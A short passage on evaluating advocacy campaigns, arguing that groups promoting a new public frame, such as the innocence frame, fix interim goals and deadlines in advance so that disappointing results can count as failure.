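Advocates may object that two years is too short. The innocence frame took hold more than a decade after the first innocence projects began, so a two-year test would have counted them as failures. A group that expects to need longer can set smaller goals for the early years, such as unprompted mentions in bellwether interviews, and a later date for the frame share. But it has to fix those dates at the start, because if it can extend the deadline after every disappointing result, no result will count as failure. It should also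 tell its donors at the start which programme it will close or change if the result is bad.
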